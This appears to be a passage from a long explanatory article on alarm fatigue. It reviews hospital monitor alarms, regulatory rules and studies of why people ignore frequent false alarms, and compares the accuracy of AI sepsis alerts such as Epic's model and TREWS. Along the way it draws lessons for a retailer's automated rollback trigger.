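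### Deaths and the rules that followed

In 2010 newspapers reported the death of a patient at a prestigious American hospital. The monitor had raised several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. According to Drew and colleagues, federal investigators concluded from this that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Few cases link alarm fatigue to a death so directly, and even here the investigators inferred the link from what the nurses remembered.

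The Joint Commission's 2013 alert gathered reports of this kind. Besides the 80 deaths mentioned earlier, ECRI lists 13 patients who permanently lost some function and five who needed extra care or a longer stay. The alert also drew on data from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, whose database held 566 alarm-related deaths. In its press release, Joint Commission (2013) described the two counts as covering a similar period, but by Becker's ASC's dates they overlap by only 18 months. The FDA's count ran from January 2005 to June 2010 and the Joint Commission's from January 2009 to June 2012.

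Neither number measures deaths from alarm fatigue, since an "alarm-related" death can also involve a faulty or inaudible alarm. The Joint Commission acknowledged in its alert that its voluntary reports are incomplete, and nobody knows how many monitored patients they came from, so we can't calculate a rate from them. The reports also can't reliably show whether hospitals have improved since, because a hospital that begins to take alarms seriously may report more deaths than before.

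The Joint Commission's 2013 alert, *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, only advised accredited hospitals to consider its suggestions "or reasonable alternatives". *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015) describes the binding rule that soon followed, National Patient Safety Goal 06.01.01, which required hospitals to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014. Further requirements took effect in 2016.

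On 1 January 2026, the Joint Commission replaced all its National Patient Safety Goals, including the one on alarms, with a new chapter of National Performance Goals. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the change brought no new requirements. The alarm rule is now goal 01.05.01 in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). A hospital must first identify its most important alarms, considering the risk if staff miss one, its own record of incidents, and whether a signal is needed or only adds to the noise. It must then have written policies on suitable settings, when staff may change or disable an alarm, who has the authority to do so, and how staff respond to alarms and check that they work.

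The rule requires someone to be responsible for every important setting, which would have helped the patient with 211 alarms an hour. But it sets no maximum number of alarms, minimum precision or response time, so a hospital could comply fully and remain as noisy as before. The retailer could write the same policy for its rollback trigger in an afternoon, starting with who may switch the trigger off.

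### Fewer alarms

The largest reduction in alarms was at Boston Medical Center. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that most of the noise on a general ward there came from heart-rate warnings that stopped by themselves once the rate returned to normal. The hospital widened the heart-rate limits to 45 and 130 beats a minute and turned the remaining alarms into crisis alarms, which sound until a nurse attends to them. Audible alarms on the ward fell by 89%. Staff recorded no harm from missed alarms, and emergency calls for resuscitation fell by half.

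This was a before-and-after comparison on one ward, where resuscitation calls are so rare that they could have halved by chance. Still, the design is interesting because it made each alarm louder and harder to ignore while making alarms much rarer overall. Drew and colleagues objected to one detail, the Boston team's decision to also give crisis priority to accelerated ventricular rhythm. They saw no reason to disturb nurses for a rhythm that needs no treatment.

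Wider limits have had mixed results elsewhere. Ferreira and colleagues describe a study by Clemenson and Tellson on a children's unit, where widening the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% reduced nonactionable alarms by up to 43%. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) combined new default limits with a training session for nurses in a 20-bed unit for heart and transplant patients. They reported in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that these changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

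Waiting briefly before sounding an alarm prevents alarms for problems that correct themselves. In the San Francisco recordings, monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 25 of these episodes lasted 10 seconds or more, and only 12 reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. A 30-second delay would have limited the true alarms to those 12 episodes, but all 12 were life-threatening, and nurses would have been alerted to each one half a minute later. A 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms and still caught all 12.

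For other measurements, a longer wait looks safer. Changes in one part of the heart tracing can mean that the heart is short of blood. The guideline definition requires such a change to last at least a minute, but Drew and colleagues found that 91% of alarms for these changes ended within a minute. For blood oxygen, Welch calculated that increasing the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70%. That calculation used stored recordings, so it didn't measure how the longer delay would affect patients. The retailer can run the same calculation on its own logs, but it would also need to find out separately what effects a longer delay would have.

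Changing electrodes daily is the cheapest remedy. In 2013 Cvach and colleagues reported that it reduced alarms per bed by 46% on two adult wards at Johns Hopkins. Most later projects combined new electrodes with skin preparation, training and new alarm limits, so we can't tell how much the electrodes contributed. The San Francisco data give some reason to doubt that they contributed much, since few of the false alarms there came with a poor signal. New electrodes can't help when the patient is moving or the monitor isn't using its best lead. They probably help more with technical alarms, the second largest group in that study.

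Nurses can correct bad defaults by setting limits for each patient, but they already have too much to do. In a trial published in 2018, Bonafide and colleagues tested a way of prompting them. They randomly assigned eight units of a children's hospital either to continue as usual or to discuss the patients with the most alarms at the daily safety huddle, a short staff meeting about risks on the unit. Staff held 580 of these discussions. The units that held them had only two fewer alarms per patient per day than the others, with a confidence interval from seven fewer to six more. But the patients staff discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day than patients they didn't discuss.

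Bonafide and colleagues attribute the difference to each unit discussing fewer than one patient a day, too few to affect the total. This is plausible, though the comparison between patients wasn't randomised, and some of the patients with the most alarms may have had fewer later without any help. For someone running an alarm system, the result suggests that the remedy can help but that meetings may be a poor way to deliver it. Drew and colleagues propose that the monitor prompt the nurse instead. If it detected that a patient's heart rate averaged 135, it would display a prompt to consider raising the limit.

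Setting alarm limits for each patient can also increase the number of alarms, as it did in a 24-bed heart and chest surgery unit that Arkilic and colleagues studied. A nurse who tightens the limits for a fragile patient will hear more alarms, but the extra alarms may be useful.

The last remedy is to monitor fewer people. Christiana Care, a hospital system in Delaware, added national guidelines on who needs heart monitoring to the electronic form doctors use to order it. Dressler and colleagues reported in 2014 that the number of patients on monitors outside intensive care fell by about 70%, while deaths and emergency calls stayed stable. With fewer patients on monitors, there are fewer alarms, both true and false. The remaining alarms should also be more precise, because the patients who stay on monitors are the ones most likely to have a real problem. This remedy doesn't help in intensive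 care, where everyone needs a monitor.

Reviews that pool these efforts are less favorable than the individual reports. Ferreira and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms. Two 2026 papers even disagree about the result of one study. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) reports that total alarms fell 31% in a study by Lewis and Oster after a unit adopted CEASE, a package that covers communication, electrodes, appropriate monitoring, setup and education. *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses* (Stirner, Rester and colleagues, 2026) lists the same study among three in which alarms increased.

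### Less fatigue, faster responses, healthier patients

A hospital has to decide what to measure if it wants to know whether it has reduced alarm fatigue and not only alarms. Michels and colleagues found that many publications on alarm fatigue never formally define it. They propose a common definition in which repeated exposure to frequent or nonactionable alarms leads to sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness among healthcare professionals. This raises the risk of late or inadequate responses, with possibly serious consequences for patients.

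The definition is broader than the one by Ruskin and Bliss at the start, which covers only slower or fewer responses, because it includes how nurses feel. Most researchers measure alarm fatigue by asking nurses. Michels and colleagues counted 16 uses of questionnaires and six of observation or direct measurement, such as timing responses. Under the broader definition, a training course could count as a success if nurses felt less worn down afterward, even if they took just as long to reach the bedside.

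A review by Stirner and colleagues found 17 studies of ways to reduce alarm fatigue among intensive care nurses, and reports that fatigue fell in 12 of them. But only eight of the 17 measured alarm fatigue itself, and only five of those eight are among the 12. The other seven of the 12 measured supposed causes, such as the number of alarms or the noise on the unit. One of the five that measured fatigue is a 2016 project by Sowan and colleagues, but its title contradicts the claim that fatigue fell. The improvement was statistically significant in just three studies. Only one of the 17 was a randomised trial, in which Bi and colleagues tested training with 93 nurses in China and found a significant reduction in fatigue on a questionnaire.

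A few researchers have timed nurses' responses. In the 2026 study of a behavioural reminder, nurses received a low-cost prompt that reinforced their training in alarm management. Their response times were 15% to 23% shorter, depending on the type of alarm, while the comparison group's did not improve. The intervention didn't change the monitors, so nurses can evidently respond faster without a reduction in alarms. Studies that only count alarms can't show whether fewer alarms alone would speed up responses.

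There is little evidence about how reducing alarms affects patients. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that researchers had rarely measured what happened to patients. They warn against reading the results as proof of better safety. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and could not establish that quieter units were safer, that combined programmes worked better than single measures, or that the gains lasted. In a German programme it describes, noise fell modestly, and part of the improvement had been lost by the later follow-up.

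Evidence is lacking partly because a trial would need so many patients. In the San Francisco units, 17 of 461 patients (3.7%) had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. A trial with a good chance of detecting a one-quarter drop in that rate would need nearly 6,000 patients in each group, which in total is more than two years of admissions to all five units. Randomising whole units instead of individual patients would require still more. Counting alarms takes only a few weeks, and the monitor does it automatically. This difference largely explains why hospitals know much more about their alarms than about how quieter monitors affect patients.

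## Why do people respond less to alarms that are often wrong?

A nurse who is slow to answer an alarm may not believe it, may have stopped noticing the sound, or may be busy with another patient. Researchers call all three alarm fatigue, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The best-known explanation is distrust, or the cry-wolf effect, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz explored in *Cry Wolf* (1984). If distrust is the cause, people should respond less as the share of true alarms falls, even when the number of alarms stays the same, and they should respond more again after a run of true alarms. Probability matching, a more specific version of this idea, predicts that the share of alarms people respond to will be about the same as the share they expect to be true. They would respond to about a quarter of the alarms from a system that is right a quarter of the time.

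Desensitisation means reacting less to a signal after encountering it many times. It should affect true alarms as much as false ones. People would respond best to a new alarm in its first weeks, and changing the sound might restore some of the lost attention.

If people respond less because they are overloaded, their response should depend on how busy they are, and extra true alarms should reduce it as much as extra false ones.

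These causes are hard to separate on a hospital ward, because a patient with many alarms usually has many false ones and may also need a lot of care. Laboratory experiments give researchers more control.

### Ignoring alarms in the laboratory

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or none.

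People who match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true are right less often than they could be. If a quarter of alarms are true and a student answers a quarter of all alarms at random, the student will correctly answer 1 alarm in 16 and correctly ignore 9 in 16, and so will be right 62.5% of the time. A student who ignored every alarm would be right 75% of the time but would miss every real problem.

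In the first experiment of *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm warned them of faulty containers. The alarm always went off for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The share of faulty containers differed between groups, so the alarm's precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of the alarms at the lowest precision and nearly all of them at the two highest.

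When alarms were often wrong, students on average seemed to answer them about as often as they were right, but many individual students did not. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. If a team's engineers answer half of their alarms on average, the team should therefore check whether each engineer answers about half, or whether some answer them all and the rest have stopped answering.

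The experiment also counts against desensitisation and overload as general explanations. The detector's error rates imply that students whose alarms had 90% precision received about 73 alarms per 100 containers, while those whose alarms had 10% precision received about 42. The students who got the most alarms were the most willing to answer them. However, all the students knew the precision in advance and worked for less than half an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of hearing the same alarm for years.

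### Compliance and reliance

People also learn from an alarm system when it is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alarm. An engineer at the retailer complies by withdrawing a version because the trigger fired, and relies on the trigger by leaving a new version alone all day because the trigger hasn't fired.

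Meyer proposed the distinction in 2001. In theory, compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and reliance on how often silence correctly indicates that nothing is wrong. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures. Some had no help with the gauge, and others had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The main experiment had 80 trials, half of them with a failure.

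| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 seconds |

Both faulty aids were right on 60% of trials, but the one that gave false alarms did more damage. It announced every failure, yet students using it took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no aid. They agreed with 93% of its true alarms and only 35% of its false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge before they answered.

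Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid gave an alert, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. But they stopped assuming that no alert meant no failure, and caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed by watching the gauge themselves. This extra monitoring worsened their joystick control.

The false alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory hadn't predicted. The aid that raised them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet their joystick control during these silences was worse than that of students with the perfect aid. An earlier experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone. Frequent false alarms also drew their attention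 towards the gauges.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms do more to convince them that the whole system is faulty. The interruptions themselves may also have been disruptive. With only eight students per group, the experiment was too small to show which explanation is right. In the study by Manzey and colleagues, students still trusted a system with many false alarms when it was silent. That may be because they had no gauge to check. An engineer usually has a dashboard open, so a noisy trigger could slow the retailer down even on days when it doesn't fire.

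### Nurses on camera

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether nurses respond more slowly after many alarms that require no action. They placed up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and recorded 36 nurses caring for 40 patients over 210 hours. Half of the patients were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. When possible, they chose patients whose alarm rates were in the top quarter for the unit.

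Research assistants and then a doctor reviewed the recordings. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. By this standard, 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward. About three-quarters of the intensive care alarms were accurate, so nurses there could usually trust the monitor's readings but had good reason to doubt that they mattered.

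The researchers then timed how long nurses took to enter the room or look in through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm. They counted only alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room, and grouped the times by the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the average times from their statistical model.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
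|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the raw ward times, the median response was a little faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with at least 18 minutes after fewer than 30. Most of the danger is probably in those very late responses.

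Distrust could explain this result, but desensitisation and overload could explain it almost as well. When 99% of alarms require no action, the number of nonactionable alarms nearly equals the number of all alarms. The sample was also too small for the researchers to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each patient was.

A larger study by the same team followed in 2017, with 100 patients and 38 nurses on one unit of the same hospital and 551 hours of video, and this time the researchers could adjust for other influences. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable, and the number of recent nonactionable alarms had no effect on response time. The larger study therefore did not confirm the most direct evidence that nonactionable alarms slow nurses down.

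Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses with one patient responded to alarms in 3.5 minutes and those with two or more in 10.6 minutes, as we would expect if overload slows responses. Nurses took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed treatment, and 10.7 minutes otherwise. Distrust could explain this difference, since one true alarm makes the next more believable, but those patients may simply have been more ill. Nurses in their first year took half as long as their more experienced colleagues, who had had more time to learn how rarely alarms matter and to get used to the sound.

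The nurses also responded much faster to actionable alarms. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average of under one minute for these, compared with seven minutes overall. The hospital takes this as a sign that nurses were good at predicting which alarms would be important. Part of the gap may instead come from how quick responses affect the way alarms are classified. If an oxygen reading dips and recovers before anyone arrives, reviewers will probably class the alarm as nonactionable, but a nurse who arrives in 30 seconds may treat the patient, which would make the same alarm actionable.

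Johansson and colleagues found that more alarms barely slowed the response to serious ones in the three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added only one second. They confirmed low-severity alarms in a median of 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added a second. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the alarms they thought most important, though confirming an alarm does not necessarily mean examining the patient.

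### Repeated reminders to doctors

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of overload from those of desensitisation. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City. The clinics' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

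Clinicians with more patients or appointments accepted reminders at about the same rate as the others. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient within a year.

Lack of time alone could explain much of the 30% drop. The median was 3.2 reminders per appointment. If a doctor only had time to act on a fixed number of reminders, the share accepted would fall by 24% when the total rose from 3.2 to 4.2, even if the doctor still read and trusted them.

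Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. Responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, but late in the season patients were more likely to have had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' response to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

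The result for repeated reminders is harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as a form of overload because clinicians must spend effort dismissing them. But a doctor who has already rejected a reminder for a patient also has good reason to think it is wrong the next time. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Either they were judging whether each reminder suited the patient, or some clinicians override nearly everything. Nobody reviewed whether the overrides were correct, so we can't tell from the study how many harmed patients.

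### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers get an alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. But controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond to it late. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

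Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but there are good reasons to expect a weaker cry-wolf effect here than in a hospital. Precision was 53%, compared with 1% on the children's ward, and in the chemical plant experiment most students answered nearly all alarms once precision reached 70%. Controllers also watch the aircraft on radar, so they seldom have to decide from the alert alone. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), a second report on the research, found that controllers relied on the alerts more when a conflict was hard to visualise.

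In three further experiments, Manzey and colleagues tested the value of independent information by letting students inspect a container before deciding. When the check took about eight seconds away from their other task, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no one ignored nearly all of them. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little. But when students also had a third task, those with the least precise alarms began to ignore most of them again.

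Distrust and overload therefore seem to work together. People have a reason to skip alarms that are often wrong, and they are more likely to skip them when they are busy. Checking alarms also reduced how much other work people got done. Students whose alarms were right at most half the time completed about 61 orders in their other task when they could check the alarms, compared with 75 when they couldn't.

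*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) found that 313 of 315 air traffic conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. Alerts came about once a day, too few to overload anyone. The paper suggests that a cry-wolf effect is more likely when false alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms.

A missing response doesn't prove distrust either. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. A controller has nothing left to do if the conflict has resolved itself or they have already dealt with it.

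### When is it reasonable to ignore an alarm?

The students who ignored nearly all their alarms at 10% precision made the best choice they could. They couldn't check the alarms, and they lost two points for any wrong decision, whether they missed a fault or reworked a good container. Under those rules, students would score highest by answering every alarm if precision is above 50% and none if it is below.

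In a hospital, missing an emergency is far worse than checking on a patient who doesn't need help. If 1% of alarms are actionable, answering one is worthwhile as long as responding to a real problem prevents more than 100 times the harm that a needless response causes. A single walk down the corridor easily meets that condition when a child may have stopped breathing.

Nurses get too many alarms to respond to each as if it were the only one. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) gives a figure of up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care. A nurse with three such patients who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 15 of every 24 hours to answer them, and other patient care would suffer. Some alarms have to wait, and nurses can reasonably decide which ones based on what they know about the patient.

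That judgment can fail. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 11 interview studies with 249 nurses, quote one whose patient had had false low-oxygen alarms for several days. When the monitor sounded again, the nurse assumed it was another false alarm, finished sending off a blood sample, and then found that the patient had turned blue. The nurse may have estimated the alarm's precision accurately, but a quick look at the patient would have been a small effort compared with the risk.

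Manzey and colleagues recommend that when people can't check an alarm and a miss would be very harmful, managers should require them to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already do this with collision warnings. When people can't check alarms but precision is above 50%, they recommend automating the response, because people would follow nearly all the alarms anyway. That advice assumes that false alarms and misses are about equally harmful. It also doesn't fit the retailer well, because the retailer's engineers can read the failed conversations before deciding.

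### Matching the remedy to the cause

The retailer's trigger fires 17 times a year, or about once every three weeks. If engineers ignore it, the number of alarms is very unlikely to be the reason, so sending fewer messages would not help much. Removing five of the nine false alarms would raise precision from 47% to 67%, which might be enough to change how engineers respond. Attaching a few of the failed conversations to each alarm should also help, because engineers could then check it quickly.

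An alarm on every conversation would create a different problem, because engineers couldn't read about 1,900 false alarms a day even if they trusted them. Grouping alarms with the same cause into one message would reduce the interruptions, even if the share of messages that are right stayed the same. When engineers respond less for several reasons, a team can look for clues in its own records. Overload is a likely reason if responses are slower on busy days, and distrust is a likely reason if they are slower after a run of false alarms. A steadily weaker response to a new alarm whose precision hasn't changed would suggest desensitisation.

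Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate even if people respond to the remaining alerts exactly as before. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. If pharmacists had always overridden half of the original alerts, removing that half would double the acceptance rate from 7% to 14% without any change in behaviour. To find out whether pharmacists are paying more attention, it would be better to compare their responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

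Asking people how tired they are of alarms can also be misleading. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians described less fatigue from poor alerts, and one explained that they didn't rely on those alerts at all. A survey could record that clinician as free of alert fatigue, even though they probably wouldn't read an important warning from the same system.

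## What happened when hospitals turned on AI sepsis alerts?

A bedside monitor usually compares one measurement with a limit. Many hospitals now also use prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a particular illness from many facts in their record. These models' alerts resemble the retailer's trigger more closely than a heart-rate alarm does, because they come from a statistical model and staff can check them before acting.

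The most widely used of these models in American hospitals look for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* puts sepsis deaths at about 21.4 million worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis until it is well advanced.

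### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model works in four steps.

1. Staff and devices enter vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders and other facts into the patient's record.
2. Every 15 minutes, the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100.
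3. If the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.
4. The nurse or doctor examines the patient and decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics.

Researchers at the University of Michigan ran what they described as the first independent test of the model, using 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7% of the patients developed sepsis. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives its recall as 33% and its precision as 12%. Even if staff evaluated each patient only once, at the first alert, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

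Epic's documents had reported a much higher area under the curve, 76–83%, than the 63% the Michigan researchers found. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened.

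Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that the low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the low one. Changing the threshold also could not have improved the area under the curve, which measures performance across all thresholds.

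Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Since the model flagged nearly 7,000 hospitalisations, staff would have had to evaluate about 38 patients for each of the 183. That might be worth the effort to catch such a dangerous illness, but only if staff kept checking carefully after dozens of alerts that changed nothing.

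Many of the correct alerts probably changed nothing either, because an alert is nonactionable if it arrives after the doctor has ordered treatment. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up study in which accuracy fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

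### A pause when the patients changed

In April 2020, Michigan Medicine paused the model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) used records from Michigan and three other health systems to check whether the number of alerts had risen. It compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

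| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. Even if every patient who would have set off an alert had stayed, the cancellations alone could have raised the share of patients with an alert to at most 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day, which Wong and colleagues attribute to COVID-19.

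Michigan withdrew the alerts because of noise. The number of alerts had risen, as the nurses complained, but the study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the alerts had become less precise. Precision might even have risen, because the remaining patients were more seriously ill. But even a correct alert could have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly around bacterial infections, and a patient whose organs were failing because of a virus might need different treatment.

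We also don't know how much the pause harmed patients. The 183 patients in the earlier Michigan study whom doctors had not treated promptly came from about 45 weeks of records, so in normal times switching off the alerts would have removed roughly four potentially useful warnings a week. The number could have been higher or lower during the pandemic, and staff might not have acted on the warnings anyway. The pause also saved nurses on overloaded wards the time they had spent on alerts, but nobody measured how much. We therefore can't say whether the hospital made the equivalent of a false rollback.

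A hospital could learn more by muting the alerts but leaving the model running. It could later count the patients the model flagged before their doctors recognised sepsis.

### Why clinicians answered TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another model, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), and introduced it at five hospitals. After feedback from clinicians, they made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. This probably delayed some warnings, but it prevented alerts for patients who had a risky pattern of measurements and no such sign.

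*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters, or about one alert for every 15 encounters, compared with almost one in five at Michigan. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The system flagged 82% of sepsis cases.

The 38% isn't directly comparable with Michigan's 12%, because it depends on what clinicians decided after seeing the alert, whereas the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria afterwards. A quick dismissal could also count as an evaluation. Still, clinicians didn't ignore these alerts, even though most of those they evaluated were not confirmed cases. This fits the chemical plant experiments, in which people kept responding to imprecise alarms when they could check them easily.

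In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were about 18% less likely to die in hospital than the others, after adjustment for differences between patients.

All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt with late confirmation, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians are likely to confirm quickly when the symptoms are clear, and patients with unclear symptoms may be harder to treat. A busy ward may also be slow both to answer alerts and to provide other care. The researchers could adjust for what was in the records, such as how ill each patient was, but not for everything clinicians saw at the bedside. Prompt responses may well have saved lives, but we can't tell from this study how many.

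Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared TREWS, making it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor cleared through the agency's 510(k) process. In that process, the FDA assesses whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so clearance doesn't require a randomised trial showing fewer deaths. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites the 18% figure.

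### A better model with the same precision

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Hospitals can adjust it using their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, which had resumed its alerts by then. The new version's area under the curve was 82–92%. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13–26% for the new one and 7–14% for the old one.

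Michigan had the lowest precision of the four, and its results show why nurses might not notice the improvement.

| Michigan | First version, 2018–19 | Second version, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 7% | 4.1% |
| Recall | 33% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 17% |
| Precision | 12% | 13% |

The new version caught a much larger share of cases at the same false alarm rate, but sepsis was rarer among the patients in the second study, so precision barely changed. The studies defined sepsis differently, and the second included emergency visits that didn't lead to a hospital stay, which may explain part of the drop in the base rate. Michigan could instead use the new version to reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which would lower recall.

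These precision figures count each patient once, but the model scores a patient every 15 minutes, and one patient's score can exceed the threshold many times. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, only 2–4% came in the four hours before sepsis. For a nurse who receives every alert, precision is therefore far lower than the per-patient figures. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

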